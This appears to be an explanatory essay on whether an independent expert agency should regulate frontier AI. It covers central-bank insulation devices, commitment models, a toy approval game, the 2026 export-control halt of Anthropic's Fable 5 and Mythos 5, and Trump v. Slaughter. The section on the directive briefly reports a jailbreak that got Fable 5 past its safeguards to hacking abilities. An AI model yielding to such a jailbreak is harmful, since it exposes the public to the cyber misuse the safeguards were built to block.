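# Independent Expert Agencies and Public Control of Advanced AI

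## What an independent expert agency is, and who oversees frontier AI now

An independent agency is a public body with legal power over a field, run by people whom elected officials cannot freely instruct or dismiss. The usual examples are central banks, which set interest rates, and commissions that license nuclear reactors. People often add drug regulators, although the U.S. Food and Drug Administration fits the definition poorly. Over the past few years, many people have proposed an independent agency for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

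The proposal seems to put the public in charge of frontier AI, but it would hand the decisions to experts the public cannot vote out, so it is unclear whether the public would be controlling AI or giving control away. The companies concede that these decisions belong to the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". But society can only answer through an institution, and the choice of institution determines much of the answer.

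Delegation, as political scientists use the term, means that elected officials transfer the power to make decisions to an unelected body. Ministers delegate to their departments every day and take back decisions they dislike. An independent agency differs because of insulation, the legal and practical devices that keep elected officials from steering its individual decisions. Insulation makes interference slow and public but not impossible, because legislators can still repeal the law that created the agency.

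### The devices of insulation

The simplest way to protect an agency's independence is to give its leaders fixed terms that outlast the tenure of the politician who appointed them, staggered so that seats fall vacant one at a time. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A one-term president can therefore expect to fill only two seats through expired terms, too few for a majority. The protection is weaker in practice because most governors leave long before their terms end.

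For-cause removal is a rule that keeps a president from ending an official's term early over a policy disagreement, by allowing dismissal only for stated faults. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, Congress listed inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The strength of this protection depends largely on what counts as a cause and who decides. When President Trump tried to dismiss the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, he alleged that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down the FTC's for-cause rule.

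A government that wants to influence an agency with one head has to pressure only that person, but with a board of five or seven it has to win over or replace a majority. For several American commissions, Congress also allowed no more than three of the five members to come from the same party. But a president can weaken a board by leaving seats empty, without having to show cause. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and could not rule on any appeals in that time.

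A government that cannot dismiss a regulator can still weaken it by cutting its budget. The Fed avoids this risk by funding itself from interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress does not set its budget. Other agencies charge fees to the firms they regulate, which protects them from a hostile legislature only if they can spend the fees without yearly approval. Fees also give the firms some leverage, which can lead to capture. Capture is the steady shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry or another narrow group.

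Secure tenure and funding do not stop a minister from giving an agency instructions. That requires a legal ban, and the European Central Bank has probably the strongest. Under Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, its decision-makers may not seek or take instructions from any government or EU institution, and the governments promise not to try to influence them. Without such a ban, an official whom nobody can dismiss may still have a legal duty to obey. American law seldom goes so far. In February 2025 President Trump ordered most independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review before issuing them, though he exempted the Fed's monetary policy.

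The remaining device is the agency's control of its own staff. If an agency hires, promotes and pays its own people, a government cannot easily fill it with loyalists or remove its specialists. If the law also lets it exceed civil service pay, it can compete with the industry for the same experts. For frontier AI, where companies pay very high salaries, this provision may matter more than any rule about removal, because even a commissioner with a fourteen-year term can decide very little without competent inspectors.

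### Formal independence, actual independence, and independence to do what

Scholars turn these devices into numbers by reading statutes. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, coded sixteen features of central bank law from 0 (no independence) to 1. A governor with a term of more than eight years scores 1 on that item, a four-year term scores 0.25, and a governor who serves at the executive's pleasure scores 0. They sorted the features into four groups and took a weighted sum:

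$$L = 0.20H + 0.15P + 0.15O + 0.50B$$

Here $H$ covers the rules about the bank's head, $P$ who makes monetary policy, $O$ the bank's stated objectives, and $B$ the limits on lending to the government. Lending limits get half of the weight, which makes sense for a body that can print money, but they have no obvious counterpart for an agency that tests AI models.

Fabrizio Gilardi built a more widely applicable index. *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002) scores many kinds of regulators from 0 to 1 under each of five headings: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board members, its relations with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and the extent of its regulatory powers. The agency's overall score is the simple average of the five.

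Both indices measure independence in law, and an institution can be more or less independent in practice. Cukierman and his colleagues therefore also counted how often central bank governors changed. Argentina had nearly one new governor a year between 1950 and 1989, regardless of the term set by statute. Across developing countries, turnover was correlated with inflation, while the legal index was not. Martino Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, compared a set of West European regulators and concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. His concept of de facto independence also includes independence from the regulated firms, which a statute can hardly guarantee.

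The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has five members with staggered terms, and lawyers long counted it among the independent agencies. Yet its statute has no clause restricting the removal of members, and for decades courts assumed one. In November 2026, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term*, in The Straits Times, reported that the President had announced on social media that the SEC's chairman would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence". Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. One post about vocabulary is weak evidence, but this is an unusual way to announce an independent commission's rules.

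Agencies also differ in what they are independent to do. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose one's aims, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach aims set by others. They argued that a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence. The Bank of England fits this model closely. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's committee chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. The Fed has somewhat more freedom, because Congress told it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

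In AI, this distinction separates two jobs that proposals tend to conflate. One is setting the goal, which means deciding how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable or how capable a system may become. The other is choosing the tests, setting thresholds on them and reading the results, which a different body might do. OpenAI's statement covers both. It proposes limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and it suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text. An agency that chose the gauge would have instrument independence, and one that chose the limit would have goal independence. It is far from clear that the two can be separated as neatly for AI as for inflation, because there is no measure of catastrophic risk comparable to a price index.

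### Three model institutions

Advocates most often cite the Federal Reserve as a model. The President appoints its governors, the Senate confirms them, and the law allows their removal only for cause. Interest rates are set by a committee of all seven governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents, whom no elected official appoints. The Fed also funds its own operations.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The commission licenses the building and running of reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. Congress sets its budget, and the commission recovers most of the money in fees from the companies it licenses. Its statute lists the same grounds for removing a member as the FTC's did. In June 2025 President Trump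 dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of these grounds.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the evidence for a new drug is strong enough for it to be sold. It is the standard example of approval regulation, in which a product may not be sold or used until an agency has judged the evidence for it sufficient. The FDA has almost none of the usual legal protections for an agency's independence. A single commissioner runs it, answers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services and can be fired by the President at any time. Congress funds a little over half of its budget and industry fees cover the rest. In 2011 the Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, publicly overruled the commissioner on whether an emergency contraceptive could be sold without a prescription to girls under 17, which drew attention because it almost never happened. Custom, a demanding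 legal standard of evidence and a large career staff give the FDA much of the independence that the Federal Reserve gets from law, but a government willing to ignore the custom would face few legal obstacles.

### Who can test, fine or stop a frontier developer

In the United States the testing body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Department of Commerce. It works with developers by agreement and cannot demand a model, fine a company or forbid a release. By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report called it an "independent division" of the department, but it is not independent of politicians. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. His successor,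 Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since doubled as acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

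CAISI is not the only agency involved in testing frontier models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigns the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) it cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

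Ten days later the government stopped two models anyway, under a different law. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He required it to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), so the company switched off both models for every customer. In effect the letter was a halt order, a binding order to stop the training, release or use of an AI model, though export law was not written for that purpose.

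The two sides describe the cause differently. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, and called the evidence narrow. An unnamed senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the vulnerabilities. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic supported letting government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that the government had not followed such a process in this case.

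The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to work with it on standards for future models. Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, language the FDA uses. *Anthropic Export Controls*, from The AZB, reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, notes open legal questions about using export controls this way. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request and with no published order. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, was complaining in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on "unspecified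 criteria". The Anthropic and OpenAI cases support the claim that the criteria are unspecified better than the claim that the administration regularly prevents releases.

Since then the administration has mostly asked developers to cooperate. On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading developers, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI risks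 to the President and his chief of staff, and its charter reportedly raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Several American states have gone further than Washington. ARI counts three that have passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the post is elected and so deliberately not insulated from politics. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a federal bill that would write CAISI into law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, let it collect fees and pay experts above the normal federal scale, and have it license private auditors of the large developers.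 Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director, and the summary mentions no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so CAISI would gain money and staff but no more independence from the government than it has now.

The European Union has the fullest set of powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models through an AI Office in its digital department. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. These powers do not expressly include stopping a training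 run.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and its head is a Commission official whom it can reassign. Yet the same Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other parts to act "independently, impartially and without bias". The AI Office seems fairly well insulated from national governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. But the Commission is a political body with an industrial policy for AI, and the European Parliament can dismiss all the commissioners by a vote of censure.

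The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has a strong laboratory but no legal authority. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests models before release with the developers' consent. The Associated Press puts its yearly budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. If a company declined to hand over a model, the institute could only tell ministers.

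| Body | Legal powers over frontier developers | Who can dismiss its head | Who sets its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None; tests by agreement | The Secretary of Commerce, at will | Congress, yearly |
| Department of Commerce (US) | Export licences, with civil and criminal penalties | The President, at will | Congress, yearly |
| AI Office (EU) | Through the Commission: documents, tests, fines, recall from the market | The Commission, under EU staff rules | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, on the Commission's proposal |
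| AI Security Institute (UK) | None; tests by agreement | Its department, under civil service rules | Its department, from money that Parliament votes |

None of the four is an independent agency in the sense defined above. CAISI would score zero on Gilardi's items for the head's appointment, term and dismissal, since a single minister controls all three. The two specialist testing bodies have no power to stop a model, and the two bodies that do, the Department of Commerce and the European Commission, are political executives. An independent agency for frontier AI would therefore be new on both sides of the Atlantic.

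Some people want legislators to create an independent expert agency for AI because they think only officials insulated from elections and lobbying could hold such a rich industry to limits that cost it money. Others think politicians whom voters can punish should make decisions this important, and that insulating officials mainly hides who made them. Still others would rather have government license private evaluators, or supervise a regulator that the industry funds and runs, since the private sector already has the expertise and pays the salaries that attract it. Some democratic theorists oppose giving experts this power at all, arguing that government by experts, however able and honest, is not government by the people.

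## The case for an insulated expert agency

Advocates of an insulated agency for frontier AI argue that legislators know too little about the technology to write good rules for it and pass laws too slowly to keep the rules current. They also argue that politicians cannot credibly promise to stop a dangerous model that could be very profitable, and that politicians will use their power over AI companies to help some firms and punish others. The first two arguments are reasons to delegate, but a government could do that by hiring experts into an ordinary ministry. Only the last two are reasons to keep ministers from overruling those experts, so the case for insulation depends on them.

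### Knowledge and speed

James Landis, a former SEC chairman, made the classic argument from expertise in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He argued that regulating an industry takes specialists who deal with it every day, which neither legislators nor judges can do. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, applied similar reasoning to machine learning. Buyers can judge most products for themselves, but learning systems can fail in ways that even their makers cannot explain. When IBM's Watson computer answered "Toronto" to a quiz question about American cities, its engineers could only guess why. Tutt took three signs that a product needs a safety agency from Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's proposal for an FDA for financial products: it takes expertise to see how the product might fail, evidence of failure comes late, and the damage can be severe. He added that one central agency could attract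 scarce specialists more easily than fifty states or ten departments could.

Congress also gave up some of its own expertise in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions since the 1970s. Few people dispute that legislators need technical help, but an agency can have expertise without being insulated. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has built a strong laboratory inside a government department. On this point, advocates of insulation can argue at most that good scientists may prefer to work where a minister cannot suppress their findings.

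One argument for an expert agency is that AI changes faster than statutes do. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, wrote in the New York Times in January 2023 that Congress could not possibly pass a law for each use of AI, and that an agency could move faster and reverse its own mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Europe's experience supports this view. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules aimed at general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

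Tutt thinks legislatures are also slow because they wait for a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than a hundred people, and the following year Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs. He hopes an agency with a broad mandate could act before people die. But legislators can get most of this speed by letting any official, independent or not, fill in the details. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it lets the Commission, a political body, change that figure without a new law.

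### Promises that politicians cannot keep

The third claim comes from economics, and it holds even if politicians are neither ignorant nor corrupt. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government wants to discourage people from building there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people believed this, nobody would build. But once the houses are standing, dams are the best policy, and everyone can work that out in advance. So people build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

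Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, used the idea to explain inflation. In a simplified version, the government wants to minimise a loss $L$:

$$L = \pi^2 + \lambda (y-k)^2, \qquad y = b(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is output measured from its normal level. The government wants output to be $k$ above normal, and $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. The second equation describes how inflation affects output. Workers and firms sign wage contracts based on the inflation they expect, $\pi^e$. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more, and $b$ measures how much more.

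The government chooses inflation after people have signed their contracts, so it takes $\pi^e$ as given. Its best choice satisfies

$$2\pi + 2\lambda b\,[\,b(\pi - \pi^e) - k\,] = 0$$

People understand the government's incentives, so they expect the inflation it will choose. Setting $\pi = \pi^e$ removes the surprise, so the economy gets inflation of $\pi = \lambda b k$ and no extra output ($y = 0$).

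If $\lambda = 1$, $b = 1$ and $k = 2$, and everyone believes the government's promise of zero inflation, the loss from keeping that promise is 0 + (0 − 2)² = 4. The government's best choice, however, is to break the promise and set inflation at 1, which raises output by 1 and cuts the loss to 1 + 1 = 2. Once people expect inflation of 1, its best choice becomes 1.5, and once they expect 1.5 it becomes 1.75. The process stops at 2, where raising inflation further would increase the loss. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, twice what it would have been if the government had been able to keep its promise.

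Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the public does and leaving that person alone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the banker chooses inflation of 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, and output is normal, as before. By the public's weights, the loss falls from 8 to 1 + 4 = 5. The public does better by delegating to someone who doesn't share its preferences, provided the government cannot fire or instruct the banker when a little extra inflation looks attractive.

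In this simple version, a banker who cared only about inflation would do best, with a loss of 4. Rogoff's own model also includes unexpected shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, and a banker with no interest in output would respond to them by tolerating needlessly deep recessions. He concluded that the ideal banker dislikes inflation more than the public does, but not infinitely more. By the same reasoning, even advocates of insulating an AI regulator should not want one who cares only about safety.

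Concern for reputation may be a substitute for insulation. In a second 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon showed that a government may keep its promises if breaking one today means that nobody believes it tomorrow. This works less well for a government that expects to lose the next election. Separately, economists disagree about whether independent central banks lowered inflation.

### An approval game

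The same reasoning applies to approving AI models. The game below illustrates this with invented payoffs. A developer first chooses whether to build a safe or an unsafe model. The government then sees the finished model and approves or blocks it.

| Model | Decision | Government's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Approve | 4 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Approve | 2 | 3 |
| Either | Block | 0 | −1 |

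The developer earns more from an approved unsafe model because skipping safety work saves money and time. The government prefers a safe model but still gets a payoff of 2 from an unsafe one, because it values the tax revenue and the lead over foreign rivals more than it fears the risk.

When an unsafe model is ready, the government approves it, because approving gives the government a payoff of 2 and blocking gives it 0. The developer foresees this and builds the unsafe model, which gives it 3 instead of the 2 it would get from a safe one. Threatening to block unsafe models doesn't change the outcome, because the developer knows that the government would lose by carrying out the threat. If the decision instead belongs to a regulator who must block unsafe models and whom the government cannot overrule, the developer would get −1 from an unsafe model and 2 from a safe one, so it builds the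 safe one. The government then gets 4 instead of 2 because it gave up the power to approve unsafe models, and the regulator never has to block one.

The argument depends on the government's payoff of 2 for approving an unsafe model. If ministers expected voters to blame them for an accident before the next election, that payoff might be negative, and they would block the model even without an independent regulator. I expect the payoff to vary with the type of risk. Ministers may well tolerate a small chance of catastrophe some years away, but they have good reason to act when someone tells them that hackers could attack the banks next week.

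The regulator must also be able to tell safe models from unsafe ones. If it catches an unsafe model with probability $p$, the developer can expect $3(1-p) - p = 3 - 4p$ from building one. That falls below 2 once $p$ exceeds one quarter, so with these payoffs even a mediocre regulator is enough. Wrongly blocking safe models does more harm. If the regulator does this with probability $q$, a safe model is worth only $2 - 3q$, and the developer builds one only if $4p - 3q > 1$. A regulator that blocks safe and unsafe models equally often never meets this condition, however strict it is, because its decisions give the developer no reason to invest in safety.

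### The June 2026 directive

Advocates fear that politicians would block models in this way for reasons unrelated to safety. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic is the best test of that fear. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 as a general-use version of Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The next day, the company called on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026).

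The trouble began with Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

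The government blames Anthropic for this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government. Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved. One of the additional organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties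 to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic disputes the refusal and the seriousness of the flaw. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

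Outsiders cannot settle who is right about the phone calls, but the weaknesses of the process are easier to establish. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department applied that rule to every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had long taken the opposite view of cloud software in its published opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

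The department loosened the controls in two steps without publishing a standard for either. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5 but left those on Fable 5 in place. When the department lifted the remaining controls four days later, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). No developer could test a model against that criterion before releasing it.

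Anthropic also had reason to suspect a grudge. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its models and labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation the government had never before given an American company. In March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction and described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to a litigation update from Chambers. Her ruling concerned the earlier dispute, not the motive for the June letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining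 what threat it was addressing.

The administration's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 counts against the theory that officials held a grudge against Anthropic, because the request shows they were worried about more than one company. But the administration only made a request of OpenAI, while it threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. If true, that would justify the difference, but nobody outside the government can check the claim.

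The episode fits the claim about favouritism better than the claim about broken promises. The administration took about a day to stop a flagship product from a company valued at $965 billion. But it had announced no rule beforehand, so the developer could not have built the model to satisfy one. In terms of the approval game, the government showed it was willing to block a model but gave developers no clear reason to build safer ones.

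Insulation would have solved only part of this problem. Congress could require the Commerce Department to publish its criteria, give reasons and allow appeals without making the decision-makers independent. Anthropic complained about the lack of such a process. A letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) raised similar concerns about process and transparency, while insisting that the government could not be passive about these models. Independence matters when a president follows the procedure but wants a particular result. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios, who called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime". If a separate agency issued the licences, companies would have less need to please the President, but only if Congress also stopped the Commerce Department from using export law to override the agency.

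### Proposals for a public AI agency

People had been proposing a public AI agency for a decade by then. *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016), a blog post for a conference at Yale Law School, began with a Google self-driving car that had hit a bus in California. Google's engineers could not decide how much the car was to blame. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, developed the idea in his 2017 article. He wanted an agency to sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and leave most of them alone. It could make companies disclose how the riskier ones work and require approval before anyone used the most dangerous. For example, a company might have to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

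Tutt's article is less definite about insulation. Its summary lists political independence among the requirements for regulating algorithms, but the text leaves open whether the agency should be independent or politically accountable. He leaned towards the design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the President could then dismiss only for cause. A federal appeals court had just ruled that design unconstitutional, so he suggested a commission as a fallback. The Supreme Court struck down the bureau's removal rule in 2020, and its *Slaughter* decision now threatens the commission design too.

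The idea reached Congress after the release of ChatGPT. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license models above a capability threshold and could revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted an FDA-style safety review before wide release. He also suggested a cabinet-level organisation, which would be nearly the opposite of an insulated agency because the President could dismiss its head at will. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

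In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that would make developers of advanced general-purpose models register with an "independent oversight body", which would issue licences and audit companies. The framework set conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff but did not mention fixed terms, protection from dismissal or separate funding, so "independent" seems to have meant mainly independent of the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warned that FDA-style oversight could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies opportunities to capture the regulator.

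Later bills gave the work to ordinary government departments. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of senators proposed a review office inside the Commerce Department. In California, legislators passed a bill that would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within a state agency, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal gave up the idea of an independent body in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who did not take part. The department probably appealed to them because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already employs scientists with security clearances, but the President can dismiss the Secretary of Energy at any time.

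In 2026 the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act followed the same pattern by leaving CAISI under the Secretary of Commerce. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted a plan that went further, calling for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Semafor.

In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to create a commission that would license the largest online platforms. Though not meant for AI, the commission was the most insulated design of these years. It would have had the same five-member, two-party structure as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Senate never voted on the bill.

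## The case for leaving the decision with elected officials

If Congress set up the Warren–Graham commission today, the President could dismiss its members whenever he disagreed with them. That follows from the Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority wrote into American constitutional law the old view that, in a democracy, anyone who uses the government's power to coerce must answer to someone voters can remove.

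Defenders of political control agree that politicians need expert advice, but they think elected officials, or people those officials can dismiss, should decide whether to stop an AI model. Halting a model could cost a company billions of dollars and take a useful tool away from millions of people, while leaving it running could expose the same people to a disaster. Tests can measure what a model is able to do, but not how much danger is worth accepting in return for better medicines or a lead over China. Defenders of this view want that judgment made by someone who can lose office if the public hates the result.

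Defenders of elected control also doubt that insulation produces neutral experts. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch tells the story of William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whose dismissal in 1933 led the Court to approve independent agencies two years later. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. He seems to have been appointed more for party loyalty than for technical skill, and once in office he told newspapers that the commission had been spreading socialist propaganda.

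### From officer to president to voter

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the majority, starts from the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to a single President. One person can't carry out every law, so the President needs officers, and Roberts reasons that they use the President's power rather than their own. If the President can't dismiss them, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters who dislike the outcome won't know whom to blame. Roberts takes this last point from Alexander Hamilton, who argued in *The Federalist* that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". James Madison described the alternative in 1789 as a "chain of dependence", in which officers depend on the President and the President depends on the community.

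Madison was speaking in the first Congress, which had to decide who could dismiss the new Secretary of Foreign Affairs. Some members thought the Senate had to agree to any dismissal, and others thought Congress could choose a different rule for each office. Madison's side won by arguing that the Constitution had already given the power to the President. The Supreme Court relied on that debate in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when it upheld Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

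Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court made an exception and let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal because it thought their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. *Slaughter* overrules that case. Roberts points out that the FTC now makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Enforcing a statute against private parties in these ways is executive power, so the President must be able to dismiss the people who do it. An AI regulator with any real power would do at least one of these things.

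Chief Justice Roberts accepts, however, that Congress may set up independent bodies to assist with its own work, and he cites an older distinction between suing people and only investigating and informing. Congress could therefore probably give the head of a laboratory that tested AI models and reported to Congress a term protected against removal. The Office of Technology Assessment once reported to Congress in a similar way, though it had no laboratory. It is less clear that such a body could force a company to hand over a model. It could not order a halt, so a removable official would have to read its report and decide whether to order one.

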